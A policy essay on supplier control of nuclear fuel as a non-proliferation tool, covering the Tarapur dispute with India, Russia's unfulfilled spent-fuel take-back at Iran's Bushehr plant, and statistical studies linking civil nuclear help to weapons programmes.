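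The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a brief by an American non-proliferation group, accused India of breaching the Tarapur agreement. India maintained that after 1993 it could use plutonium from the spent fuel for any purpose, including weapons. The brief argued that India would have no such right and had already broken its obligations by announcing that it would not perform them. Much depends on whether the restrictions outlived the agreement. The safeguards agreement with the IAEA was to last only "during the term of the Agreement for Co-operation", which favors India's position, but the guarantee against weapons use has no end date of its own, which gives the critics' view some support.

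### The spent fuel left at the site

By 1980 India held about 200 tons of American fuel, from which it could separate more than a ton of plutonium, according to the NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky. A ton of plutonium is about 125 of the IAEA's significant quantities. India had a reprocessing plant at Tarapur, but the United States would not agree that safeguards could work there.

India held that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, the restrictions on the fuel it had already received would end. Rowen called the plutonium "a kind of hostage" and thought "blackmail" was not too strong a word. Carter saw the same danger and concluded that he should send the fuel. He told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) that this would avoid the risk of India claiming an American breach and reprocessing the fuel it had. Deputy Secretary of State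 Warren Christopher warned senators that India might also withdraw from its safeguards agreement.

Carter's policy gained time, but it would also enlarge the plutonium stock that worried Washington. At the ratio Gilinsky gave, each annual shipment would eventually add about 100 kg. A supplier that sends fuel without taking back the waste gives the customer a counter-threat, which grows with every delivery.

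The dispute was still unsettled in June 1993, four months before the agreement expired, when an American embassy official said that Washington would react "very sharply" if India reprocessed the fuel. An arrangement signed in 2010 allowed India to reprocess American-origin fuel in two new, inspected plants. Chellaney (2010) pointed out in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that the United States kept the right to suspend that consent on its own. Two years later, India had built neither plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

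### France takes over, and others follow

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the uranium on the terms of the 1963 agreement. French law, unlike American law, did not require inspection of all India's plants. Rao explained the plan to parliament that October, in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). France did not object to reprocessing but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993, and Rao rejected this. The United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America* records that India and the United States nevertheless amended their agreement on 30 November 1982. France became the supplier.

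The change was technically easy because India made its own assemblies and needed only the enriched uranium. A country that imports finished assemblies would have found it harder. India still needed American consent, since it had legally committed to using no other fuel. The United States had reason to consent, because keeping the agreement in force also kept the restrictions on the spent fuel.

France stopped supplying uranium for Tarapur in 1993, when the 30-year agreement ended. It offered to continue if India signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India refused. According to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), engineers at Tarapur planned to run the reactors on a mixture of uranium and plutonium from the spent fuel, which they said would last until 2010. The cutoff therefore gave India a reason to separate plutonium, an awkward result for any government that wanted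 it to separate less. China sold India enriched uranium for Tarapur in the mid-1990s, and Russia did so in 2001.

In 2006 Russia agreed to supply India with a limited amount of additional fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group barred its members from selling fuel to India, but RFE/RL (2006) reported that Russia relied on an exception for preventing a nuclear hazard. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from some of its rules, which allowed ordinary trade to resume. Tarapur's two original reactors ran at 90 and 99 per cent of capacity in the spring of 2010, according to *Nuclear treaty benefits start to flow*, an article by the consultancy Amritt.

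A supplier's refusal to sell fuel works only while every other capable supplier also refuses. Tarapur needed about 20 tonnes of uranium a year, which one willing seller could provide. The suppliers' common rules reduced the number of sellers after 1993, but India needed only one government with a reason to make an exception.

### What the pressure achieved

The plant kept running, though at low output for years. In the October 1982 debate, a member of parliament said it was operating at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity.

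India did not accept full inspections. Carter tried to win over a friendlier Indian government in 1978, but the historian Sarkar (2019) concludes in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* that his visit "achieved little of substance". India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the 2008 settlement left its military plants closed to inspectors. The threat to withhold fuel was probably too weak because it affected only one 380-megawatt power station, while Washington wanted access to plants that India considered vital to its security and could run without American fuel.

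The threat also gave India a reason to prepare for another. Rao told parliament in 1981 that India had tested alternative fuels and that Tarapur would keep running if American supplies stopped. The 2008 agreement between India and the IAEA, quoted by the Indian Society of International Law (2008), ties India's acceptance of inspections to uninterrupted fuel from several countries and support for a strategic fuel reserve.

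The United States got part of what it wanted. Tarapur was still under inspection in 2010, and that year India agreed to conditions on reprocessing American-origin fuel. The earlier fuel supply may have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States had sent no fuel for about 30 years.

Defenders of the cut-off can reply that it was always directed at other governments as well as India. Those governments could see that India's refusal had led to lost electricity, an idle fuel factory and dependence on a series of temporary suppliers. Testimony cited at the Senate hearing named Argentina, Israel, Egypt and South Africa as countries that also stood to lose American supplies under the 1978 law. Gilinsky warned that if India escaped the law, others would soon ask to do the same.

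The State Department expected a cut-off to have the opposite effect, strengthening those in India and elsewhere who wanted to produce their own fuel, free of foreign suppliers and inspectors. The lesson a government drew probably depended on what it could build. For a country with no enrichment programme and little money, accepting inspections was the cheaper way to keep its reactors running. A country with its own nuclear engineers could treat Tarapur as an argument for building an enrichment plant.

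## Taking back spent fuel

Tarapur's spent American fuel stayed in India, and its plutonium gave India a counter-threat. A supplier can prevent this by taking spent fuel back. Russia promised to do so for Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, which led the United States to stop opposing the plant. The reactor started in 2011, but its spent fuel is still in Iran.

### From the reactor to the supplier's store

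Spent fuel comes out of a reactor hot and intensely radioactive. Operators move it to a pond near the reactor, where water carries off the heat and blocks the radiation. A year later, a tonne of fuel still gives off roughly 10 kilowatts of heat. After five years it gives off about 2 kilowatts, which makes it much easier to seal in a container.

Workers then lower a thick steel cask into the pond, load it under water, lift it out, and drain and dry it. A cask for the VVER-1000, the Russian reactor type at Bushehr, weighs more than 100 tonnes and holds about a dozen assemblies. IAEA inspectors can count the assemblies during loading, then seal the lid. The cask travels by rail or ship, and inspectors or the supplier can check the seal when it arrives.

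The supplier can store the fuel or reprocess it. Russia sends spent VVER-1000 fuel to Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, where wet and dry stores serve all Russian reactors of this type, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom expands fuel reprocessing complex*. The Mayak plant in the Urals did not receive its first batch of this fuel for reprocessing until December 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Reprocessing plant at Mayak to begin reprocessing of VVER-1000 fuel* (2016). Whether the supplier stores or reprocesses the fuel makes little difference to the host country, since the plutonium is out of its reach either way.

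### How much plutonium a reactor leaves behind

A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and turns a third of it into electricity. If it runs at 90 per cent of capacity, it releases about 985,000 megawatt-days of heat a year. Each tonne of fuel yields 40,000 to 50,000 megawatt-days before operators discharge it, so the reactor discharges 20 to 25 tonnes a year. If the spent fuel is one per cent plutonium, a year's discharge contains 200 to 250 kg of plutonium, or 25 to 31 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

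Henry Sokolski, who heads an American non-proliferation group, gets nearly the same answer in *Something to Talk About* by starting from the heat instead of the tonnage. He assumes that each megawatt-day leaves 0.25 grams of plutonium, which comes to 246 kg for the same year.

Even a punctual supplier can't empty the pond, because the newest fuel always has to cool. Suppose the reactor discharges 22 tonnes once a year and the supplier collects each batch the day its cooling period ends. The stock then stops growing at these levels:

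| Cooling period | Spent fuel in the host country | Plutonium in it | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 44 tonnes | 440 kg | 55 |
| 3 years | 66 tonnes | 660 kg | 82 |
| 5 years | 110 tonnes | 1,100 kg | 137 |

The core holds still more. A host country that expelled the inspectors and had a reprocessing plant could therefore make many bombs even under a perfect take-back scheme. But the scheme does cap the stock of spent fuel. Without any collections, the same reactor would have left 440 tonnes in the pond after 20 years, four times as much as under the five-year rule.

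### Leasing, take-back and the right to refuse reprocessing

Under a lease, the supplier still owns the fuel and the customer pays to use it. Under a take-back contract, the customer buys the fuel and agrees to return it once it has cooled. Under a consent right, the customer keeps the spent fuel but may not reprocess it without the supplier's approval.

| | Lease | Take-back contract | Consent right |
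|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the spent fuel in the pond | Supplier | Usually the customer | Customer |
| Planned destination | Supplier's country | Supplier's country | The customer decides |
| If the supplier does nothing | The fuel stays, as the supplier's property | The fuel stays, as the customer's property | The fuel stays, and the ban on reprocessing continues |

A supplier with a consent right can keep a ban in force, at least on paper, by doing nothing. Under a lease or a take-back contract, however, the supplier has to send casks, find storage and settle who pays, and any delay leaves the plutonium with the customer.

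The United States has mostly relied on consent rights, as it did in the dispute over Tarapur's spent fuel. It also negotiated a consent right with Iran. According to PBS's *Iran Primer* (2010), the two governments initialled an agreement in January 1978, a year before the revolution. Under it, Iran would ask permission to reprocess American-supplied fuel, and the United States would treat its requests no worse than other countries'.

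A supplier with the right to stop a customer from reprocessing spent fuel can also choose to allow it. According to an article quoted in *Making nuclear fuel under NPT* (2025), in the early 1980s the United States let Japan separate plutonium from American-origin fuel, and it later gave the same permission to the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community. The supplier's policy can change in ways that the customer's neighbours would not welcome. Taking the spent fuel out of the country avoids this risk because the customer no longer has the fuel.

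### Soviet take-back and what ended it

The Soviet Union routinely took back spent fuel from the reactors it exported. It supplied the fuel for the reactors it had built in Eastern Europe and Finland, and took it back after it had cooled for several years, generally without charge. Its customers had no reprocessing plants. In Eastern Europe, Moscow also had enough political power to insist on the fuel's return.

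Both conditions weakened after 1991. Russia wanted to charge commercial prices for taking back fuel, which had been free, and its new environmental law restricted imports of foreign nuclear waste. Former allies that did not want to pay built their own storage facilities. Finland kept sending fuel from its Loviisa plant until 1996, when a Finnish law ended the exports. Money and domestic law kept the fuel with its users, and they could end the scheme even if none of these governments wanted plutonium.

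Russia changed its law in 2001 to allow commercial imports of foreign spent fuel. The atomic energy ministry, Rosatom's predecessor, hoped to earn up to $20 billion by importing 20,000 tonnes, or up to $1 million a tonne, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. The ministry was already discussing very different terms for Bushehr's fuel.

### Bushehr before the return clause

A German company began building a nuclear plant at Bushehr in 1975 and left after the Iranian revolution. Russia agreed in 1992 to complete a reactor there, and in 1995 it signed a contract worth about $800 million. *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* (Hibbs, 2014) quotes Article 5 of the 1992 agreement, which promised Russian fuel, in finished assemblies, for the plant's whole life. The agreement seems to have contained nothing about spent fuel.

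The public learned this in July 2002, when someone leaked ministry papers to Greenpeace. The atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, had just told Russian television that Iran had agreed to return the fuel. But a paper the ministry had written for the Kremlin, quoted in Dawn's *Iran's N-waste stirs fear*, said that the question was "absent in the agreement" between the two governments and that negotiations were under way.

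A deputy minister, Valery Lebedev, denied it and insisted that the agreement on building the plant already included a return provision, according to Dawn's *Russia to take back N-waste from Iran*. But Digges (2002) reported in mid-August that his ministry had since undercut his claim by drawing up documents to guarantee the fuel's return, which it expected to sign by the end of the month. Officials could not say whether Iran would pay. The two governments did not sign for another two and a half years.

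The delay was partly about money. In April 2003 Rumyantsev indicated that Russia would pay Iran to get the fuel back, although the ministry hoped to charge other countries for taking theirs. A seller has to offer payment only if the buyer owns the fuel, so this was not a lease. Some Western analysts later blurred the difference. Ivan Oelrich, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Iran's commercial reactor is not the problem*, described the Russians as "in effect leasing the fuel" and concluded, on the assumption that the fuel would leave Iran, that Iran would be unable to extract the plutonium.

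### What the United States got in 2005

Washington had wanted Russia to abandon the Bushehr project. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in June 2003 that Iran could build more than 80 nuclear weapons from five or six years of Bushehr's fuel if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a reprocessing plant. But American officials had already told Russia in July 2002 that they would drop their public objections if Russia took steps such as requiring Iran to return the spent fuel, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*.

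On 27 February 2005, Russia and Iran signed an agreement under which Russia would supply fuel for the Bushehr reactor for ten years and Iran would return the spent fuel for storage at Zheleznogorsk. DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal* (2005) reported that Russia included the return condition to meet Western concerns and that Tehran had at first rejected it. The Bush administration did not publicly criticise the agreement, and Crail's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences* dates the end of American opposition to its signing. American officials later cited Bushehr as proof that Iran could have nuclear power without its own enrichment plants.

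The agreement was weakest on its most important terms, the timing and cost of the returns. Both governments kept these confidential and still disagreed about who would pay, Bellona reported. A Russian expert told Arms Control Today that the first fuel would go back in 2011 at the earliest, assuming the reactor started in late 2006 and the fuel needed two years in the pond. Other Russian officials told the Americans three to five years. Without a published date, no outside government could show that a return was late.

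The United States also gave up its objection before Russia had delivered any fuel. After that, only Russia had commercial leverage over Iran, because it could have withheld the next reload until Iran returned the spent fuel from the previous one.

### Deliveries, start-up and later fuel

Russia had the first fuel ready in April 2005 but held it for more than two years, amid the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme and delays at the site. Iran then gave a written guarantee that it would use the fuel only to generate electricity at Bushehr, as World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading starts at Bushehr 1* recounts. Eight shipments arrived between 16 December 2007 and 28 January 2008. They contained 180 assemblies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran* (2008). Of these, 163 made up a full core and 17 were spares.

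Technicians began loading fuel into the core in August 2010. They had to remove it the following February because a broken pump had shed metal particles into the cooling system. The reactor started in May 2011 and joined the grid that year.

In 2012 the operators unloaded the core a second time and moved the fuel to the pond. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* gives metal fragments left from the pump failure as the likely reason, and adds that the IAEA apparently did not get a full account. Fuel removed from a reactor early contains plutonium better suited to weapons, because more of the plutonium turns into isotopes that make a bomb harder to build the longer the fuel stays in. According to Sokolski's *Blocking Iran's Other Option* (2026), the Pentagon sent drones to watch the plant. The operators reloaded the fuel and restarted the reactor in December.

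When Hibbs wrote in 2014, Iran had no fuel contract beyond the first ten years, only the general promise in the 1992 agreement. TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements* reported that in November 2014 Russia and Iran agreed to build up to eight more reactors, with Russia supplying fuel for the reactors' lifetime and taking back the spent fuel. It quoted a Rosatom spokesman, who said that the 2005 protocol had settled the plutonium question and that "all worries were gone." In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran declared that it intended to ship out all its spent fuel and would not reprocess any for 15 years.

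For the existing reactor, Russia signed a contract for a reserve reload in 2017, according to NTI's *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*. The two sides later agreed to switch to a newer type of assembly, and Rosatom's *Iran Buys New Fuel* gave 2020 as the date of the first shipment. In May 2026 Rosatom's head, Likhachev, promised to keep supplying fuel and parts (TASS's *Rosatom to fulfill all obligations to supply spare parts, fuel for Bushehr*). Russia went on selling Iran fresh fuel while the old fuel accumulated. It may have done so because, by Hibbs's account, Rosatom had lost hundreds of millions of dollars building Bushehr and saw fuel sales as a way to recover the money.

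### Whether any spent fuel has left

On 3 March 2026 Likhachev said the plant had 72 tonnes of fuel in the reactor and another 210 tonnes of spent fuel, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. Sokolski says Russia promised to take the spent fuel back but "never did".

The reactor's output supports him. Sokolski cites IAEA records that put its total production at 7.85 million megawatt-days of heat. Spread over the 282 tonnes now on site, that is about 28,000 megawatt-days a tonne, a plausible average for a mixture of early fuel removed before it was fully used, ordinary spent fuel and fuel still in the core. If Russia had taken back a large amount, the remaining fuel could not account for the electricity the plant has generated. The calculation is too rough to rule out a small shipment, but together with Sokolski's statement it makes a strong case that none of the fuel has gone back.

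Cooling no longer explains the delay. The longest cooling period that officials mentioned in 2005 was five years. Even if the reactor had discharged 25 tonnes of spent fuel in each of the past five years, another 85 tonnes would be more than five years old.

The cost may explain more of it. At the $1 million a tonne that Russia once hoped to charge, taking back all 210 tonnes would cost $210 million, about a quarter of the price of the original reactor contract. Sokolski proposes that Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state pay for regular shipments once the fuel has cooled for 36 months. Moving that much fuel is manageable. The core's 163 assemblies weigh 72 tonnes, so 210 tonnes is about 475 assemblies, or 40 cask loads.

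### How dangerous the stock is

If plutonium makes up one per cent of the spent fuel, the pond contains about 2,100 kg of it, or roughly 260 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Sokolski estimates the same weight but counts "more than 200" bombs because he allows 10 kg for each. He calculates the weight from all the heat the reactor has produced, so his total must include some plutonium that is still in the core. The amount in the pond could therefore be somewhat lower, though hardly by enough to change the argument.

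Iran would still have to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and it has no known reprocessing plant. Sokolski relies on a 1977 study by the General Accounting Office, the American government's auditor. The study examined a design for a small plant that would fit in a warehouse, take up to six months to build, and yield its first bomb's worth of plutonium after ten days. Iran did separate small amounts of plutonium in experiments in the 1990s, but it would still be far from having a working plant that can handle fuel too radioactive for anyone to approach.

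Experts also disagree about the plutonium's quality. Crail wrote in 2010 that a reactor like Bushehr does not normally produce plutonium suitable for weapons, and that inspectors would notice the early shutdowns needed to improve it. Sokolski disagrees, citing the US Energy Department's conclusion in the 1990s that plutonium from ordinary spent fuel is usable in weapons. He is probably right about this, and the IAEA's 8 kg figure also applies to such plutonium. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi has argued that Sokolski overstates the danger, according to Exchange Monitor's summary of their exchange, *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards*.

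I find the timing more troubling than the total. Just 800 kg of spent fuel, or about two assemblies, contains one significant quantity of plutonium. The IAEA inspects Bushehr every three months, but it estimates that plutonium in spent fuel can be converted into weapon components in one to three months. The cameras store their pictures until inspectors arrive. Sokolski writes that after the 2015 deal the agency asked for cameras that would transmit images continuously, and Iran refused. Such cameras would cost far less than removing the fuel and would reveal a diversion sooner than the current ones, but they would leave the plutonium at Bushehr.

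### The evacuation of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Three days later, 639 Russians were at Bushehr, and Likhachev had lost contact with the heads of Iran's nuclear industry. Iran reported attacks on the site in March and again in late April. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

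Rosatom withdrew its staff from Bushehr in stages. The last large group, of more than 200, left in April, according to an August report in The Insider. By mid-June, 20 engineers remained (Interfax's *Russia continuing active work on construction of Bushehr NPP* (2026)). The first five specialists returned in August, during a ceasefire, and Likhachev warned that a full return would have to wait for a settlement between the United States and Iran (World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026)). By 11 October, 135 staff were on site, according to Sputnik's *Rosatom Returns 135 Personnel to Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant in Iran* (2026), and a month later Likhachev planned to raise the number to 300 (RT's *Лихачёв заявил, что доведёт число сотрудников на АЭС «Бушер» до 300* (2026)).

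Likhachev said the evacuation had not affected the working reactor. Iran owns and runs it, and Russian specialists come for maintenance. Most of the evacuated staff had been there to build two more reactors, so few of them were involved with the spent fuel. The evacuation is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a supplier's staff leave a plant they run.

The inspectors' absence mattered more, because for about six months, twice the usual interval, nobody from outside checked the fuel on site. Inspectors visited Bushehr several times in October and November 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), and the next inspection that the agency reported there was on 1–3 June 2026. When they returned, Bushehr was the only declared nuclear facility in Iran where the agency could meet its obligations. The agency reported no diversion there.

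Nobody could have begun shipping the fuel out during those months, because the 100-tonne casks would have had to travel through a country under air attack, the supplier's crews had left, and there were no inspectors to seal the lids. Take-back reduces the danger only from fuel that has already left. If Russia had collected each batch after five years, the pond would have held at most 125 tonnes when the war began, and the other 85 would have been in Siberia.

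## Whether supplier control held back weapons programmes

Tarapur and Bushehr can't show how often a supplier's control of fuel keeps a government from seeking nuclear weapons, because nobody knows what India or Iran would have done without that control. Political scientists have instead compared countries, recording the nuclear help each had received by each year and testing whether those with more help were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb.

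The main studies examine whether civil nuclear trade spreads weapons at all, so they provide only indirect evidence about supplier-retained control. If reactor exports turn out to be fairly harmless, suppliers' controls might be the reason, or there might have been little danger to control.

### What the studies counted and found

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. According to Fuhrmann, this was true even of help that looks innocent, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors.

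*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counted only "sensitive" help, meaning bomb designs, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, and assistance with enrichment or reprocessing plants. It excluded reactors and fuel services. Twelve countries first received sensitive help between 1958 and 1997, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000. Six other countries had built weapons without such help.

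Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country acquires weapons in a given year if it has not done so already. After adjusting for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, he found that countries with sensitive help ran about eight times the risk of those without it (the coefficient was 2.093, and *e*^2.093 ≈ 8). Given the standard error, the plausible range is about 2 to 28 times. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the ratio was about 4.

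These ratios depend on very few countries. The result remained statistically significant when China, Israel or Pakistan was removed, but removing any two of them made it insignificant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. Some of the coding is also debatable. Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that failed to get a bomb because suppliers turned it away, yet lists it as receiving French help with reprocessing from 1980.

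In a footnote, Kroenig reports a separate test of foreign help in building a research or power reactor. Countries that received this help were less likely to acquire weapons, although the difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the model. Kroenig suggests that governments may have given up the weapons option in exchange for civil technology. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's result. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as Fuhrmann's article.

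In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller studied power stations rather than agreements, using data from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent annual chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 per cent for countries with neither. When Miller counted only reactors already running, the annual chance was lower for countries with one (0.17 per cent) than for those without (0.25 per cent).

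The percentages are less reliable than they look because they rest on few cases. Working back from them gives 15 weapons programmes in total, four of which began in countries with a reactor running or under construction. Only one of those four began in a country where a reactor was already running.

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Before adjusting for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 2.7 times as high in countries with a nuclear power programme. After adjustment, they were 1.4 times as high, and the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about 7. The estimated effect of power programmes was negative in seven of Miller's nine models and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them.

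Miller also compared countries that were already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine with a nuclear power programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. The second group includes North Korea, which is hard to classify because an international consortium worked briefly on a power reactor there before the country's first nuclear test. Moving it to the first group changes the success rates to 50 per cent with a power programme and 29 per cent without.

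With so few cases, a null result can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Miller acknowledges this but replies that the usual theory predicts a large increase, while most of the estimates were small and negative. That is a good argument against the claim that reactors commonly lead to bombs, but a weaker one for the claim that reactors prevent bombs.

Kaplow summarises two more studies in *Research*. In 2014, Kaplow and Robert Brown examined technical aid from the IAEA since 1972 and found that countries that received aid related to the fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. In a 2024 re-analysis, Kaplow fitted statistical models to one period at a time and tested how well they predicted other periods. Kaplow found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over the nuclear age, which is a problem for studies that estimate a single effect for the whole age.

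| Study | What it counts | Period | Association with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil nuclear agreements | 1950–2000 | More programmes and more bombs |
| Kroenig | Help with bombs, enrichment or reprocessing | 1945–2000 | About 8 times the risk of acquiring a bomb |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | 1954–2000 | No clear difference |
| Kaplow, with Brown | IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle | From 1972 | More programmes |

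### Why the results differ

Miller lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Libya, Iraq and Syria, which all sought weapons. In such cases, the agreement may be better evidence of what a government wanted than of what the help enabled it to do.

Governments already interested in weapons may also seek reactors. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after their weapons programmes had started, so the reactors can't have caused the programmes. Miller tried to deal with this by comparing each country's reactors in one year with its weapons decisions in the next. A one-year gap helps, but governments can plan further ahead. In the late 1940s, for example, Swedish officials designed their civil programme partly to provide plutonium for a bomb.

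Suppliers may also refuse reactors to the governments they most distrust, which would make power programmes look safer than they are. Miller found little sign that this happened often. The only power programme that outsiders stopped was in Libya, which already had a weapons programme.

Miller's data start in 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, because countries that built bombs earlier had no power programme to use. Restricting the data to the years after 1968 did not change the result.

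Distinguishing between kinds of help resolves much of the disagreement. Kroenig's result and the 2014 study of IAEA aid both suggest that the danger comes from the fuel cycle. Miller's result fits this because a light-water reactor does not give its owner the means to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Fuhrmann's finding that even power reactors raise the risk is the hardest to reconcile with the others.

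Miller argues that a power programme makes a bomb easier to build but also easier for outsiders to detect and more expensive to pursue. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had a power programme and 52 per cent of the time if it did not. But they overestimated far more often when there was a power programme, so their assessments were not much more accurate overall. Countries seeking weapons were also under American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years when they had a power programme, compared with 9 per cent of the other years.

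Sanctions hurt a power programme because it depends on imports. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power stations and only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Suppliers' control might have made a difference through this dependence, but the statistical models do not include who supplied a country's fuel or on what terms. Evidence of its effect has to come from individual cases.

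### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It was also building its first nuclear power station with American equipment and planned several more, which seemed urgent after the 1973 oil crisis.

Washington used those plans as leverage against the French deal. It warned that South Korea could lose its American nuclear supplies, and made an Export-Import Bank loan for a second reactor depend on the outcome. Canada, which was also selling South Korea a power reactor, threatened to stop the sale unless Seoul gave up reprocessing. Seoul cancelled the French plant in January 1976. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom Miller quotes, judged that a cut-off "would have completely devastated" the country's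 plans for energy autonomy.

The United States also threatened its military alliance with South Korea, where it still had about 40,000 troops. Miller accepts that threats to abandon South Korea and Taiwan and cut off their aid "played a key role" in both cases.

In South Korea, the threat of losing American protection probably mattered more than the threat of losing a reactor. The government wanted a bomb because it doubted that protection, but if it had persisted, it could have lost the protection years before it had a weapon to replace it. Losing a reactor would have been expensive but survivable. Canada's part in the affair is the best sign that the reactor trade mattered in its own right, because Canada had no troops in South Korea to withdraw. But Seoul faced the Canadian and American threats together, so nobody can say whether the Canadian one would have worked alone.

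The evidence that control over fuel gave the United States leverage is stronger for Taiwan. The island imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil, and was building nuclear power stations that would run on American fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear research. Most argued that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller takes this account from a master's thesis by Alan Chang, so it is not first-hand, but it gives the officials' reasons, which is rare in this literature. Washington never had as much leverage over India, where Tarapur was one modest power station.

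Despite this pressure, Taiwan resumed secret work on reprocessing in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, an official at its nuclear research institute, had been an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor and stop the reprocessing work.

By then, Taiwan had completed six power reactors that relied on American supply, and its defence treaty with the United States had lapsed at the start of 1980. The United States got its way again without a formal alliance, which suggests that its control of fuel gave it real leverage. But Taiwan also bought most of its weapons from the United States and had no other protector, so the military relationship still mattered.

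Sweden can serve as a comparison because it had no alliance with the United States. In the early 1960s its planned power reactors were to use natural uranium and heavy water, a combination well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The heavy water came from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors with enriched American fuel would be cheaper. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage that choice.

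The switch left Sweden with American inspections, a supplier that could refuse further fuel, and plutonium less suitable for weapons. The historian Thomas Jonter, whom Miller cites, concludes that this dependence gave Washington leverage to dissuade Sweden from using its civil programme for weapons. Other considerations also turned Sweden against the bomb, but the case shows a supplier gaining influence by making a good offer, years before it had any reason to threaten to cut off fuel.

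### Iran's enrichment plants

Iran's case shows the limits of fuel control. Russia supplied Bushehr's fuel and promised to take it back, but had no control over the centrifuge plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran built those plants itself, with technology that came largely from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Kroenig counts the network's transfers as help from the Pakistani state because senior officials supported them.

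A centrifuge plant needs natural uranium, electricity and machines, so Iran could enrich uranium without the Bushehr power station or anything Russia delivered to it. While Russia was holding back Bushehr's first fuel, Iran restarted enrichment and installed about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The delay had several causes, so it was not a clear test of Russian pressure. But Bushehr was unfinished, so Iran had no nuclear electricity to lose, and it had plenty of oil and gas for generating power.

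Perfect control over Bushehr's fuel, including its prompt removal once spent, would not have reduced Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at all.

Defenders of the Bushehr arrangement can fairly say that it was aimed at plutonium. Guaranteed Russian fuel also weakened Iran's argument that it needed enrichment for its power station, but Iran kept enriching uranium. It accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, after the United States had pressed other countries to join sanctions that, as Miller points out, extended far beyond nuclear trade.

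Other governments have pursued weapons without using power stations. Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help. North Korea began building a reactor around 1980, and by the time outsiders organised real pressure in 1992, it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq and thought the country could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq then pursued enrichment instead, largely undetected.

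Even where a supplier can restrict a customer's power programme, this leverage works only if the customer believes that compliance will be rewarded. South Africa was under nuclear sanctions from the mid-1970s, but its leaders thought that opposition to apartheid would keep the sanctions in place whether or not they gave up the bomb. By contrast, the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and then waived them because it had other priorities.

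### A promise not to make fuel

The United Arab Emirates accepted a broader restriction in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. American officials and commentators came to call this the "gold standard". Cleary recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that a later agreement with Taiwan also met this standard.

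Control over fuel applies only to the reactor that uses it, while the Emirati promise applies to the whole country, including any plant it might build without foreign help. If Iran had made and kept such a promise, it would not have built its enrichment plant at Natanz. Many governments regard an inspected enrichment plant as legal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone, so opponents have to argue about the owner's intentions. In the Emirates, the plant itself would be a breach, and other governments could respond as soon as they found it.

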